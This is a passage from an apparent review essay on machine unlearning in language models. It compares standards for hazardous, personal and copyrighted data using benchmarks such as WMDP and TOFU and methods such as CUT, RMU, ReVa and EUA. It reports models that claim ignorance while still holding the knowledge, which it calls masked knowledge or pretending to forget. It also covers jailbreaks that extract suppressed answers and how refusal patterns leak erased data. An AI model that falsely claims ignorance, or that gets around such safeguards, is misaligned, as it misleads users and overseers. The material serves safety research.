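The only available prediction of what a never-trained model would say is discouraging, since TOFU's stand-in for that model made up most of its answers about the forgotten authors. Yuan and colleagues see a legal risk for a company that copies this behaviour, because someone who asked for unlearning and then sees a false statement about herself can't tell whether the unlearning caused it or the model makes things up in general. For methods that don't specify a reply, they propose maximum uncertainty about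 every next token as the target, which a developer can aim for without knowing anything about the never-trained model. BLADE's loss is a version of the same idea that stops early.

In response to this objection, *Position* agrees that a retrained model can invent answers, but argues that this has no bearing on whether unlearning succeeded. Unlearning removes the influence of F. It does not guarantee that the model will answer truthfully or decline to answer. If the never-trained model would invent something, the unlearned one should too. If the same information appears in documents the company may use, both models should give it. A developer who wants the model to abstain anyway is making a policy choice that goes beyond unlearning.

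This defends the definition, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the definition to settle what a model should say, since a model that tells users Marta Ilves has diabetes could fully meet it. A better defence is that the never-trained model makes things up only as much as the rest of its training leads it to. If its developer had taught it to say "I don't know" about people it has no information on, it would say so about Ilves too. This also makes the target slightly more predictable, because a developer can check how the model answers questions about other private people without retraining it.

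### Honesty whatever the purpose

Gu and colleagues judge an unlearned model by what it tells its users. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, they divide honesty into self-knowledge, which means recognising what one does and doesn't know, and self-expression, which means stating it consistently. They want unlearning to leave both intact on the retained material. On the forgotten material, Gu and colleagues call a reply dishonest if the model

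- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge,
- makes up an explanation or a substitute for it, or
- refuses or expresses uncertainty, then gives up that position when the user rephrases the question or asks again.

The last item covers only factual and high-risk questions, since nobody expects a model to write the same poem twice.

This rules out the substitute answers that some developers deliberately train models to give. Gu and colleagues argue that a made-up answer misleads users more than admitting uncertainty does. They also consider random output dishonest because the model doesn't acknowledge its limits. They don't rank these failures, but a plausible wrong answer such as "Dobby" can do more harm than an obviously meaningless one such as "197".

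They measure honesty on the forgotten material in two rounds. The rejection rate (RR) is the share of questions that the model declines in the first round, whether by refusing or by saying it doesn't know. They then ask whether the model is really sure that it doesn't know, and demand a yes or no. The consistency score, which they call QAMRC, is the share of first-round rejections that the model sticks to. Multiplying them gives the rejection rate after two rounds:

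RR2R = RR × QAMRC

Suppose a model declines 600 of 1,000 questions about forgotten biology and sticks to 240 of those rejections when the user asks again. Its RR is 60%, its QAMRC 40% and its RR2R 24%. Another model declines only 300 questions but sticks to 270 of them, for an RR2R of 27%. The second model declines half as often but scores higher because RR2R counts only the rejections a model sticks to.

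A high score shows that a model repeats its claim, but not that the claim is true, and Gu and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. The scoring may also be flawed. The program that detects rejections counts a bare "No" as a rejection, and they use the same program on the second reply, where "No" means the model is withdrawing its claim. Unless they made an exception, the program counted some withdrawals as consistent.

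### What nine methods did

Gu and colleagues tested nine existing methods on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The original model answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In conversation, it declined to answer 1.85% of them.

Five of the methods use loss ascent or a variant of it, and four of these wrecked the model, each cutting its correct answers on a general-knowledge test from 1,591 to 53. These methods still seemed to do well when the researchers added a fifth option, E, "I don't know", to the hazardous questions. In a repeat with a different starting model, the version trained with negative preference optimization chose E 71.0% of the time. It chose E 71.1% of the time when the researchers changed the text to "I like the weather in California". When they shuffled the positions of the options in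 a test on the original starting model, the preference fell to 19%, about what guessing would give. So the models had learned to avoid A to D and were not expressing uncertainty.

Three methods, including RMU and the maximum-uncertainty method from Yuan and colleagues, scramble the model's internal activations or spread out its probabilities. RMU best combined forgetting with general ability, with 1,597 correct answers on the general-knowledge test. But it declined only 1.36% of the hazardous questions in conversation, and 0.19% after the follow-up, mostly answering with something else. The maximum-uncertainty method declined 3.58%.

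The remaining method trains the model to say "I don't know" and adds a penalty to protect its other answers. In the repeat experiment, it declined 15% of the questions and stuck to about a third of those refusals. Its multiple-choice score fell only from 71.1% to 70.7% after unlearning, so the knowledge was almost untouched. Gu and colleagues call this masked knowledge.

Training an RMU-unlearned model to say "I don't know" raised the rejection rate to 63.4%, but only 26.2% remained after the follow-up.

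Their own method, ReVa, also starts from a model that has gone through RMU. They ask the model 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular private individual has in his brain, and tell it to admit when it doesn't know. They record the internal activations just before it replies and average them. The average, r, represents the state in which the model is about to say it doesn't know. ReVa then trains the model to reach this state when it reads text from the forget set:

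L_ReVa = average of ‖M(t) − c·r‖² over the tokens of the forget set

M(t) is the activation at token t in a chosen layer, and c sets the strength. RMU uses almost the same formula, but with a random direction in place of ReVa's r. Using r gives the scrambled model a definite way to respond.

ReVa's rejection rate was 60.9%, slightly lower than that of the method with "I don't know" training, but 45.4% remained after the follow-up. The model kept its general knowledge, and its multiple-choice score was 30.6%. It still chose the "I don't know" option in fewer than 8% of the multiple-choice questions. Over five rounds of questioning, the rejection rate fell from 64.0% to 25.5%. ReVa is a clear improvement, but a persistent user would still get a reply other than a rejection to about three questions in four.

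### True and false statements of ignorance

If a model is asked how to alter a virus and says "I don't know," the answer is true if the developer has removed the procedure from the model, but false if the developer has only trained it to give that answer. A refusal can be honest in either case because it makes no claim about what the model knows.

The two-round score does not distinguish a false "I don't know" from an unstable one. Gu and colleagues describe the rejections by their RMU model with "I don't know" training as largely false, because the model retracts most of them after the follow-up. But they also say that RMU had effectively removed the knowledge. If so, the first "I don't know" was true and the retraction was the mistake. For the method that left the multiple-choice score at 70.7%, the first statement was already false. Telling these cases apart requires a separate test of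 what the model still knows.

When Gu and colleagues applied ReVa without RMU, the model still scored about 65% on the multiple-choice questions and declined only about 2% of the questions in conversation. They conclude that the knowledge has to be removed first. The model's statements of ignorance after ReVa are therefore true only to the extent that RMU removed the knowledge. The score of 30.6% after RMU is near chance, but Gu and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back, as it has after other unlearning methods.

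Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, make the match between knowledge and speech their definition of success. They call it honest ignorance and work with multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Their benchmark contains invented people with faces and biographies. Honest ignorance has three conditions:

1. When the model must choose an answer and can't refuse, the right one should have no special rank. It should not usually come first, and it should not usually come last either, since a user could then find it by elimination.
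2. The model should say that the information is unavailable when asked about forgotten people, and should not do so about others.
3. The model should perform as well as before on everything else.

The first condition is close to what TOFU's truth ratio tests, because a model that never knew the answer would also have no preference. So the definition tests knowledge by the never-trained standard and adds a requirement about what the model says.

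Their method trains the model's knowledge and speech separately. One part of the loss lowers the probability of only the answer itself, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood". Another part trains the model to imitate a frozen copy of itself that has instructions to treat the information as unavailable. The frozen copy still contains the name and may complete it if the model has begun to write it, so the researchers delete the name from the copy's predictions before the model learns from them. A third part keeps the model's other answers stable.

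Chen and colleagues left out one part of the method at a time and showed why both are necessary. Without the part that lowers the answer's probability, one model still scored 4.10 out of 5 for appropriate refusals, but when it had to choose an answer, it was right 50% of the time, twice the chance rate. Without the part that teaches refusals, its refusal score fell to 1.09. They also tested steering, which pushes a model's activations towards refusal while it runs. The steered model was right 45.8% of the time once it could no longer refuse.

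With all parts in place, the correct answer came first 15.8% of the time, second 30.0%, third 30.0% and last 24.2%. Someone who knew these figures and always picked the best rank would be right 30% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 25% expected by chance. But the percentages fit a set of only about 120 questions, so a small leak could go unnoticed. On the benchmark's separate test set, where lower scores also count as better forgetting, the same model's multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 60.8% to 40.0%, and its word overlap on open questions fell only from 0.354 to 0.329. The model therefore forgot much less there than on the questions it was trained to forget.

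### Where the standards contradict the purpose rule

| Goal | Purpose rule | Never-trained standard | Honest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Refuse, even if the knowledge remains in the parameters. | Answer if the remaining documents are enough to work it out. | Remove the knowledge, then admit ignorance. |
| Personal data | Reply as the model would about any stranger, and never give the diagnosis. | Reply as a model without the leaked list would, even if that means a false diagnosis or a true one from another source. | Say "I don't know", even if the model guesses about strangers. |
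| Copyright | Block copying and keep the facts. | Lose whatever the model learned only from the book. | Don't invent a passage and present it as the author's, or claim ignorance of a book the model can discuss. |

The never-trained standard contradicts the rule most sharply on hazardous knowledge. *Position* states that unlearning should not suppress an ability that the never-trained model has. If a developer deletes fifty papers on a virus but the textbooks still contain enough to reconstruct the procedure, a model that refuses no longer behaves like the never-trained model. The safety team wants that refusal. The Yonsei researchers would allow it but call it alignment, so the conflict is with people who apply the never-trained standard to every request.

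With copyright, the never-trained model would not know plot details that appear only in the novel, which may be a greater loss than copyright requires. Yet it might still recite a famous paragraph that other websites quote. With personal data, the standard and the rule agree as long as the leaked list is the only source. If an old newspaper article also mentions Marta Ilves's illness, the never-trained model may reveal the illness, which the rule forbids.

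The honest standard conflicts with the rule on hazardous knowledge because Gu and colleagues require effective forgetting as well as an honest reply. A filter that returns "I can't help with that" makes no false claim, but it fails their standard if the underlying model retains the hazardous procedure. A weaker standard that only forbade false claims of ignorance would not conflict with the rule, because the safety team could meet it by having the model refuse.

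Even the weaker standard conflicts with the rule on personal data. The rule allows a developer who can't remove the diagnosis to train the model to say "I don't know of anyone by that name", because this looks like ordinary ignorance. That answer is dishonest, since the diagnosis is still in the model. After real removal the answer is true, but it may still stand out if the model guesses about everyone else. Under the rule, the model should then guess about Ilves too, which Gu and colleagues would count as fabrication.

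The novelist's case depends on how the chatbot presents its reply. If a reader asks for the next paragraph, the chatbot can honestly, and perhaps lawfully, write an original one and describe it as its own. If it presents that paragraph as the real text, it still meets the rule as long as the paragraph doesn't resemble the original too closely, but it deceives the reader. The experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues covered hazardous biology and invented personal profiles, so the evidence for one honest standard across all purposes doesn't include copyright.

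The two standards also contradict each other. A model that perfectly matched TOFU's stand-in would make up answers to about three quarters of the forgotten questions, and Gu and colleagues would call those answers dishonest. If developers taught the never-trained model to admit ignorance about unfamiliar people, both standards would require the same answer about Marta Ilves. They would still conflict over the virus whenever the never-trained model could work out the procedure. It would then answer correctly, and Gu and colleagues also count a confident reconstruction of forgotten knowledge as dishonest.

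## Hazardous knowledge: whether refusal is enough

Hazardous knowledge is the easiest of the three goals for the purpose rule, because a refusal exposes nobody and the public already knows that developers restrict such material. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that the major AI companies have frameworks for measuring and limiting biological, chemical and cyber hazards, although many details of their tests are private.

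An open refusal therefore has few drawbacks, but it may not be enough. A pattern of refusals can reveal more than a single refusal, and the model may still contain the hazardous knowledge even when it refuses to answer.

### What a pattern of refusals reveals

An information hazard is true information that could help somebody cause harm if it spread. Sometimes the hazard is just knowing which of many possible changes to a virus matters. Suppose a user has a list of 64 changes, one of which is dangerous, and a chatbot answers every question except those that touch on that one. The user can ask about 32 changes together, see whether the chatbot refuses, and repeat with whichever half contains the dangerous one. Six questions identify it, even though the chatbot never describes it. If the chatbot instead refuses to discuss any change that might make a virus more transmissible, it refuses all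 64 and the user doesn't learn which one is dangerous.

In practice, a narrow refusal would leak less than this. Few people could write a list that contains the right answer, and a chatbot that mistakenly refuses some harmless questions gives a noisy signal. But one missing detail may be very useful to someone who could write that list.

Li and colleagues faced the same problem when they published test questions about dangerous subjects. They argue, citing earlier work on information hazards in biotechnology, that a public collection of truly sensitive questions would help attackers, so they removed 122 biology questions. They print the names of their categories, such as "Bioweapons & Bioterrorism" and "Viral Vector Research", but add that a public benchmark can't list every area of dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications.

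A refusal reveals little when everybody already associates the subject with weapons, but it could draw attention to a subject that few people recognise as dangerous. A developer can reduce that risk by making the model refuse a broader subject than necessary, but the model will then also refuse researchers who need the harmless parts.

The wording of a refusal can leak information too. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* trains models to give reasons when they refuse, and a poorly worded reason can contain the answer. "I can't discuss this change because it would help the virus spread" reveals what the change does. "I can't help with making viruses more transmissible" is safer because it mentions only the subject.

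### Measuring what the model still knows

Developers mainly rely on training models to refuse hazardous requests, but users get around this with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Li and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks, so developers should make models unlearn hazardous knowledge. They needed a way to measure whether this worked.

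Their benchmark is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Gu and colleagues used its biology questions, and it also covers cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, also from 2024, has 3,668. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores

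k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 65.5% then corresponds to knowing 54% of the answers, and a score of 29.3% to knowing about 6%.

Li and colleagues distinguish general science, which a model should keep, from recipes for weapons, which it should lose, and their questions test the expert knowledge in between. This knowledge leads up to the hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms one component of it. They expect a model that loses this in-between knowledge to lose the hazardous knowledge too. To check, they gave the 122 withheld biology questions to two models, before and after unlearning, and the models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. That supports their expectation, although the withheld questions were also multiple-choice.

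A high score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge doesn't show that a model could help build a weapon, because the model may not be able to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. A low score is better evidence of safety but can still mislead. Gu and colleagues found that some unlearned models had merely learned to avoid options A to D. Bogen and colleagues note that a multiple-choice test also doesn't cover a user who supplies the missing information and asks the model to reason about it.

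### From CUT to RMU

The first method that Li and colleagues proposed, called CUT, tries to make a model resemble a novice. They give the original model two prompts, such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", and subtract its internal activations for the second from those for the first. The result, h, is a direction that stands for not knowing the subject. They then train the model on dangerous text with

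L_forget = average of ‖M(x) − (M₀(x) + c·h)‖²

M(x) is the activation of the model in training, M₀(x) is that of the original model, and c sets how far to push. A second term keeps activations on harmless text where they were:

L_retain = average of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

Li and colleagues measure both terms at a single layer and change only that layer and the two before it, so the method needs little enough computation to run on a model with 34 billion parameters. The forget set contains biology papers and text from software repositories. Li and colleagues left out the test questions because they wanted a method that removes a whole subject after seeing only samples of it.

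The conference version replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU keeps the retain term but uses a random direction instead of the novice direction, so it disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text without making the model resemble a novice.

These are the 2024 results for CUT on two open models, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
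|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. When Li and colleagues tried the method from *Large Language Model Unlearning* on Zephyr-7B, the model still scored 59.5% on biology, its general knowledge score fell to 45.2%, and its score on a conversation test fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

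They also looked for knowledge that the model might still hold without showing it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The probe did only slightly better than chance. Then they ran an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the right answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Neither check is strong evidence of removal, because a linear probe finds only knowledge that the activations encode in a simple way, and the jailbreak was tried on only two questions.

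CUT also removed too much. The models kept their scores on college biology and college computer science but did much worse on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the dangerous ones. This was partly because of the retain set. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for it, but found that retain text close to the forget set retaught the model what it had just lost. They used general encyclopaedia articles instead, which did nothing to protect virology. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

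RMU became the standard method for comparison, and later researchers have mostly criticised it for being imprecise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs activations without regard to which features they encode, although dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap in them, and proposes a more selective disturbance. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for making changes that nobody can interpret and for requiring a lot of computation. It proposes splitting activations into separate features and holding chosen ones at a fixed value. RMU needs more computation than methods like this, but far less than retraining.

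### Answers that a model computes and then withholds

Li and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge because a model may know something and refuse to say it. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked inside models to see how this happens. Their method lets whoever writes the prompt choose what the model should withhold. The prompt marks a word, such as "Paris", as something to forget, and then asks a question. They train the model with

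L = −Σ log P("forgot" | u, q) − Σ log P(r | u, q)

where u is the marked word, q the question and r the right answer. The first sum covers questions whose answer the prompt has marked, and the second covers all the others. If a user asks where to find the Eiffel Tower, the model should reply "forgot" when the prompt marks Paris, and "Paris" when it marks Japan.

A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was trained on the subject of real authors. On questions about them, it replied "forgot" 85% of the time when it should have and answered 80% of the other questions correctly. On general facts, it replied "forgot" 92.3% of the time when it should have but answered only 42.7% of the other questions correctly. A Mistral model of the same size replied "forgot" only 46.2% of the time when it should have on general facts, but answered 74.4% of the other questions correctly.

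A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. When the prompt marked Paris as information to forget and asked about the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" still appeared in the middle layers and changed to "forgot" only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models pretend to forget.

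One of their own measurements, the number of layers in which the right answer is the lens's top choice, is less clear. In models where they trained more than the last layer, the average was between 0.02 and 0.42, so if it is a plain count, as their formula indicates, the answer usually didn't come top in any layer. When they trained only the last layer, the count was zero in seven of eight tests. Training the last layer can't remove anything from the layers before it, so although the lens can show that an answer is present, a count of zero doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

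The experiments tested facts about authors and landmarks, and a model that has learned to refuse questions about viruses may work differently. If it works the same way, part of the hazardous procedure is present in its middle layers each time it refuses. Chat service users can't inspect those layers, but anyone who has the parameters can.

### Erasing first and refusing second

Yang and colleagues divide earlier methods into those that delete knowledge and those that make the model refuse. Deletion often leads a model to produce gibberish or invented answers, while refusal leaves the knowledge intact. *Distinguishable Deletion* combines the two by training the model to be uncertain about the forgotten material, then triggering a refusal when a check detects that uncertainty.

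The check uses a number called free energy. Before a model calculates probabilities for the next token, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a raw score z_v. The energy is

E = −T · log Σ exp(z_v / T)

with the sum over the whole vocabulary and T a constant. Take T = 1 and a vocabulary of four tokens. If the scores are 10, 2, 1 and 0, one token stands out, and the energy is about −10.0. If the scores are 2, 2, 1 and 0, nothing stands out and the energy is about −2.9. Yang and colleagues read low energy as a sign that the model has an answer ready, and high energy as a sign that it is choosing words more or less at random.

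This reading doesn't always hold, because energy depends on the overall level of the scores as well as on the model's confidence. Scores of 10, 10, 9 and 8 produce the same probabilities as 2, 2, 1 and 0, so the model is equally unsure, but the energy is −10.9 instead of −2.9. Energy becomes a dependable signal only because the training raises it for forgotten material and keeps it low for the rest.

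The method, which Yang and colleagues call Energy-based Unlearning Alignment (EUA), works as follows:

1. At each position in the training answers, sort the original model's scores from highest to lowest and split the vocabulary in half.
2. Calculate the energy of the low-scoring half alone. This is a high value, and it becomes the minimum for forgotten text. The energy of the high-scoring half becomes the maximum for retained text.
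3. Train the model with a squared penalty whenever a forgotten token's energy falls below its minimum or a retained token's energy rises above its maximum. Continue ordinary training on the retained answers at the same time.
4. When a user asks a question, let the model draft a reply, and average the energies of the k tokens in it with the highest energy. If the average is above a threshold halfway between the typical minimum and the typical maximum, discard the draft and send a stock refusal.

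Suppose the typical minimum for forgotten text is −6 and the typical maximum for retained text is −20, so the threshold is −13. A draft about the virus with an average energy of −7 would trigger a refusal, and a draft about vaccines with an average of −18 would go to the user. The limits come from the original model's scores because models differ widely in their usual energies. Limits that Yang and colleagues set by hand gave worse results.

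They compared EUA with RMU and others on WMDP, again using Zephyr-7B:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 25.6 | 28.8 | 49.4 |
| EUA | 25.7 | 27.4 | 52.6 |

Both methods brought the biology score down to about chance. RMU lost nine points of general knowledge here, whereas Gu and colleagues found no loss, so the loss depends a good deal on how strongly the developer applies RMU. EUA's advantage on this benchmark is small. It kept 3.2 points more than RMU but only 1.1 more than the best of the other methods, and the reported margin of error is about 2.5 points.

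WMDP is a multiple-choice test, so it can't measure the refusals. Yang and colleagues tested those on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters. Another model rated the quality of replies to forgotten questions and gave EUA 8.68 and RMU 0.26, so RMU's replies were close to useless. EUA also recognised every forgotten question, even under jailbreak attacks. A method that uses instructions and examples in the prompt recognised 77.8% before the attacks and 31.4% under them. But a separate classifier did almost as well as EUA, recognising 96.8% before the attacks and 95.6% under them. EUA's main advantage over such a filter is that it should leave less knowledge to extract if the defence fails.

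TOFU probably makes it look easier than it is to separate questions a model should refuse from those it should answer. Nothing else in a model's training resembles TOFU's invented authors, whereas hazardous virology shares its vocabulary and most of its facts with ordinary virology. A threshold that perfectly separates questions about the invented authors from other questions may make a model refuse many harmless questions about vaccines.

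### Served models and published parameters

The refusals in *Distinguishable Deletion* come from a check that runs on the model's draft. A company that serves its model through a website or a programming interface controls that check. If the company publishes the parameters instead, anyone can run the model without the check. The output should then be nonsense if the deletion worked, but it may be the hazardous procedure if the developer relied on refusal alone. Bogen and colleagues point out more generally that developers who publish a model's parameters can't enforce safeguards that belong to the surrounding system, so everyone who builds on the model has to add safeguards again.

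Li and colleagues suggest that a company serving its own model unlearn hazardous knowledge before anyone uses the model, and again after a customer trains it further on their own data. Suppressed knowledge can return once someone else controls the parameters, and Li and colleagues say that CUT doesn't prevent this in openly released models.

For a served model, refusal can be enough if the company keeps testing it, fixes jailbreaks when they appear and doesn't let customers train it out. A company that can't do this should remove as much of the hazardous knowledge as it can and have the model refuse as well. In a published model, refusal is little more than a default setting that users can change. The purpose rule correctly allows the model to refuse, but following it doesn't ensure that users can't get around the refusal.

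### Leaving the material out of the training data

A developer who worries about knowledge hidden behind a refusal could avoid teaching it in the first place. Leaving hazardous documents out before training produces the never-trained model directly, with nothing for a jailbreak to uncover in the parameters except what the model can work out from the remaining documents. Bogen and colleagues think this is feasible for material that is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. (Some dangerous documents are also under copyright, which gives a developer a second reason to leave them out.)

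For most hazardous knowledge, there is no single document to delete. Bogen and colleagues consider a request to remove all knowledge of how to make a toxic molecule. A model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum. Deleting the curriculum would remove the formulas, but also most of what makes the model useful to a chemist. The developer also has to decide before training what to delete, and mistakes are expensive to correct.

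Li and colleagues object that a user can restore the missing knowledge by training the model on it. An attacker who does this must already have the documents, which weakens the objection, but the model may still help by explaining them. Leaving material out can also make refusal less reliable, because a model that has never read about a dangerous procedure may not recognise a question about one of its steps and may answer it. A developer who leaves out the data may therefore need a separate filter that can recognise such questions.

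### Safe partial answers

A model could answer the harmless part of a question instead of refusing all of it. The three levels of knowledge that Li and colleagues distinguish are a reasonable starting point. Asked about ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, a model could explain how it spreads and how to recover from it without writing any. A student would get most of what she needs, and the company running the model would lose fewer users to blanket refusals.

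Partial answers, like narrow refusals, can reveal what is being withheld. In an example from Takashiro and colleagues, the prompt marks Paris as forgotten and asks about three cities known for the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty. The model describes Rome and New York and leaves out Paris. The reply reads well, but anyone who compares it with the question can see what is missing. A reply that described nine steps of a ten-step procedure would likewise show a reader which step to look for. It is safer to keep the whole answer general than to give details and omit one.

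The toxic molecule example shows a more basic difficulty. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe and asks the model to explain the parts he doesn't understand, or who lacks only a detail about one reaction, as in the case mentioned earlier. A model that judges each question separately will answer him, and training it to refuse obviously dangerous questions won't help, because his question doesn't look dangerous. They acknowledge that he might have found the same information with a search engine, and they don't try to settle how much the model adds. They conclude that safety depends partly on what the user already knows.

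### Different access for different users

If the danger depends on the user, a developer can offer different models to different users. Li and colleagues recommend giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original under strict guidelines. By 2024, OpenAI had given outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions, including for experiments on biological misuse. Developers then have to verify customers' identities and intentions, much as banks do under Know Your Customer rules.

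Giving vetted users access to a model that keeps the hazardous knowledge is the best available answer to the complaint that unlearning hurts defenders. Li and colleagues admit that removing knowledge of cybersecurity may harm defenders as much as attackers, because both need to know how attacks work. But it is easier to check who people are than what they intend, and those who pass the checks are often the ones with the skills to do the most harm. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Bogen and colleagues cite classes a model as high-risk if it would enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it would give meaningfully better help to someone with only basic training.

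Access tiers also mean that the hazardous knowledge survives somewhere. A developer can keep both the original model and an unlearned one, which gives thieves a reason to steal the original. Or it can keep one model that withholds knowledge from some users, as Takashiro and colleagues' method is designed to do. They imagine a company whose model answers employees' questions about confidential projects but forgets them when an outside consultant asks. Rates like the 46.2% that their Mistral model achieved on general facts would be far too low to protect the details of a dangerous virus. Neither arrangement is possible once the developer has published the original model's parameters.

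### What legitimate researchers lose

Nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about viruses has a good reason, so its answers mostly affect legitimate users. If one in 10,000 of these users is malicious, a false answer meant to waste that person's time would also mislead 9,999 students, doctors and vaccine researchers. The model could avoid this if it could identify the malicious user, but then it could simply refuse to answer that person.

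A refusal delays researchers with legitimate questions, but they know to look elsewhere. It can also include next steps, such as how a verified laboratory can apply for fuller access. A claim of ignorance can't include these without revealing that the topic is restricted. A researcher who receives garbled text can also see that the answer is useless, but not why. She may think the system has broken and rephrase the question several times.

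The loss of neighbouring knowledge is harder to notice. After CUT, Zephyr-7B did much worse on introductory virology, but a student couldn't tell from a multiple-choice score that the model now gets the subject wrong. A refusal like the one in *Distinguishable Deletion* would help even when the question is harmless, because getting no answer is better for a student than believing a wrong one.

A false procedure is the worst of these for a laboratory. A vaccine researcher might order materials and run an experiment before she discovers the error, and then she has no reason to trust the model's correct answers either. A malicious user can protect himself better because he has good reason to expect deception and can check the procedure against another model or a textbook.

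## Personal data: whether a refusal exposes the person

Under the purpose rule, a reply about Marta Ilves, the schoolteacher whose epilepsy appeared on a leaked clinic list, should look like ordinary ignorance. If the chatbot refused only questions about her, an observer could infer that she had asked the developer to erase her data. The argument is sound, but it is weaker if the chatbot often refuses questions about people who never made such a request.

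### What an observer can infer from a refusal

Suppose a developer has erased the data of 1,000 people in a population of one million, and its chatbot refuses 95% of questions about them. If users ask one question about each person in the population, the chatbot will refuse 950 of the questions about those 1,000 people. The number of refusals about the other 999,000 depends on how cautious the chatbot is in general.

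| Refusal rate for other people | Refusals about erased people | Refusals about other people | Chance that a refused person is erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 950 | 499,500 | 0.19% |
| 95% | 950 | 949,050 | 0.1% |

An observer who knows nothing about a person should start by putting the chance that the person's data was erased at 0.1%. If the chatbot almost never refuses questions about people whose data was not erased, one refusal raises that chance to about 49%. If it refuses 5% of those questions, a refusal raises the chance to only 1.9%, so an observer who concludes that the data was erased will be wrong 98 times out of 100. If it refuses questions about everyone equally often, whether or not their data was erased, the chance stays at 0.1% and the observer learns nothing from a refusal.

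The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. A chance of 0.1% is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

odds after a refusal = odds before × (refusal rate for erased people ÷ refusal rate for others)

The ratio in brackets is 950 when the chatbot refuses 0.1% of questions about others, 19 when it refuses 5%, and 1 when it treats everybody alike. A developer could limit this ratio. With a limit of 1.1, a single refusal could raise the chance from 0.1% to at most 0.11%.

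The same formula works for any reply, including "I don't know". If a chatbot says "I don't know" about 25% of strangers, makes up answers about the others, and says "I don't know" about 95% of erased people, the ratio is 3.8. This reply therefore also leaks information about who was erased, unless the chatbot gives it equally often for strangers.

Real observers often know more than the one in the example. A former partner who already thinks there is a 10% chance that Ilves had something erased would raise that to 68% after one refusal, even if the chatbot refuses 5% of questions about other people. An observer who asks several questions could learn more. At the same 5% rate, three refusals in a row would raise the chance from 0.1% to 87% if the refusals were independent. They usually aren't, because a chatbot that wrongly refuses one question about a stranger will probably refuse the next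 question about that person too, so 87% is an upper estimate.

A refusal can also reveal what was erased, because the question may already contain it. If a chatbot refuses to say whether Ilves takes epilepsy medication but says it has no information on whether she takes asthma medication, the refusal reveals her epilepsy. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that models trained to refuse can reveal what their developers tried to make them forget. They give the example of a medical assistant whose unusual refusal links a patient to HIV treatment.

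Some measures of success reward this behaviour. Chen and colleagues want a model to say that information is unavailable about forgotten people and not to say so about anyone else. That makes sense for keeping the model useful and honest. But a model that refused 95% of questions about forgotten people and 0.1% of questions about others would do very well on such a test, and it would give observers an even chance of identifying an erased person from one reply. Refusing more questions about other people, which researchers normally count as damage, makes Ilves somewhat harder to identify.

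### Early privacy research measured extraction

Some of the first research on unlearning in language models was meant to protect privacy, but researchers were worried about models reproducing memorised text, not about what a refusal might reveal. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tried to stop people from extracting such text. They cite Iruda, a Korean chatbot that produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, which led to a lawsuit in 2021. To avoid retraining the model for every request, they used gradient ascent to increase its loss on the unwanted text.

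They tested this on small models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They drew their forget sets from 15,000 passages, each 200 tokens long, that are fairly easy to extract from these models. The passages include computer code and software licences as well as ordinary prose, so most are stand-ins for private text.

They used two measures to decide when a model had forgotten a passage. The simpler one, memorisation accuracy, goes through the passage one token at a time and checks whether the model's top guess is the actual next token:

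MA = (positions where the top guess is right) / (T − 1)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage. For the other measure, extraction likelihood, the model continues the passage from its beginning, and the score is based on how many short runs of tokens in the continuation also occur in the rest of the real text. The score is averaged over beginnings of every length, because a longer beginning makes extraction easier. Jang and colleagues counted a passage as forgotten once both measures fell to or below their averages for text the model had never seen.

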